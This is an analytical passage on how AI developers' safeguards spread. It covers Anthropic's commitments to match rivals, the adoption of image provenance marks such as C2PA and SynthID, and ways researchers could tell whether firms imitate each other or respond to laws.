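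Anthropic's current policy also includes promises to match rivals' stronger safeguards. If every competitor with a model capable of automating AI research can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their protection and delay its own models until it does. This promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case. Anthropic also commits to try to match any single rival's safeguard that is better and affordable. That commitment is more useful because it doesn't depend on every competitor, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. None of the policy's four revisions since February cites a rival's better safeguard as its reason. Regardless of what rivals do, Anthropic says it will keep its biological classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

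### Provenance marks, a case where each firm needs the others

Marks that identify AI-made images have spread more widely than most safeguards against misuse. The two main kinds are signed records and invisible watermarks. A signed record is attached to the image file and identifies the tool that made the image. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, but the record often disappears when somebody takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to a website. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can find even after some cropping or compression.

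Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a group in 2021 to develop a common format for signed records, known as C2PA. Google, OpenAI and Meta joined its steering committee in 2024. Google had introduced its own watermark, SynthID, in 2023. The Future of Life Institute singles out Google's watermarking as a strength.

A mark becomes much more useful as more companies adopt it. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 pictures, half of them made by AI, and that no marks get lost. If image generators mark half of the AI pictures, 25 of the 75 unmarked pictures are AI-made, or a third. If they mark 90%, only 5 of the 55 unmarked pictures are, or about 9%. A company that marks its images therefore benefits when its rivals do too, and a shared format saves them all from building separate detectors. A biological classifier, by contrast, protects its own model from the first day even if no other company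 has one.

Governments also pushed companies to adopt these marks. The commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 included watermarking or a similar system, China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires AI-made content to be marked. Companies were worried, too, about fake pictures during the many elections of 2024. The spread of marking therefore shows that competitors can adopt a common safety measure fairly quickly when they need a shared format and expect a law. It is much weaker evidence on whether one firm's example would be enough. A determined forger can still use an open-weight image generator and delete the step that adds the mark, so even near-universal adoption leaves the same weakness as with other safeguards.

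### Observations that would separate the causes

Exemptions from the law offer one of the cleaner ways to test whether developers improve their safeguards because of the law or by imitating each other. New York's main requirements, for example, will not apply to developers below a revenue threshold. If those developers publish frameworks of similar quality at about the same time as the larger ones, the law can't be the main reason. If nearly all the improvement happens above the threshold, imitation probably has little effect. Researchers would have to compare firms with similarly capable models, since a small company with a weak model has less to protect.

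If firms add safeguards because they face the same danger, each should add one when its own tests show that it needs it. If firms imitate each other, some should add a safeguard earlier, soon after a rival does, or adopt the rival's method when another would work equally well. Arbitrary details are especially useful for distinguishing the two explanations. Two companies will both block questions about nerve agents because the danger is obvious, but if a follower's list of permitted chemistry topics has the same odd omissions as the leader's, the follower almost certainly copied the list.

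Repeated tests would show whether the protection itself spreads, as well as the documents about it. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index with 56 models, and FAR.AI plans to keep updating its leaderboard. Suppose a leading firm publishes a defence against one family of jailbreaks. If other firms' models become harder to break with that family over the next few months, but not with other families, the publication probably caused the improvement. If they become harder to break with every kind of attack, a new law or a general increase in spending would be a better explanation.

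Safeguards that a leading developer loosens can also show whether others follow it. Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, and no law or change in the danger required other firms to do the same. If they loosened their own blocks soon afterwards, they were probably influenced by Anthropic, though they might have had the same complaints from biologists. Anthropic's November decision to hold back new models until its classifiers improve allows a test of whether rivals also follow it when it becomes more cautious. If a rival delayed a finished model for the same reason, without a government request and before its own framework required it, that would be the best evidence yet for the race to the top.

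The most direct evidence is inside the companies. Planning documents would show when work on a safeguard began, whose research the engineers cited, and whether managers discussed a rival, a regulator or a test result when they approved the funding. METR now has staff at, or agreements with, both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to compare their reasons for building a safeguard, if they let it ask about those as well as whether the safeguard works.
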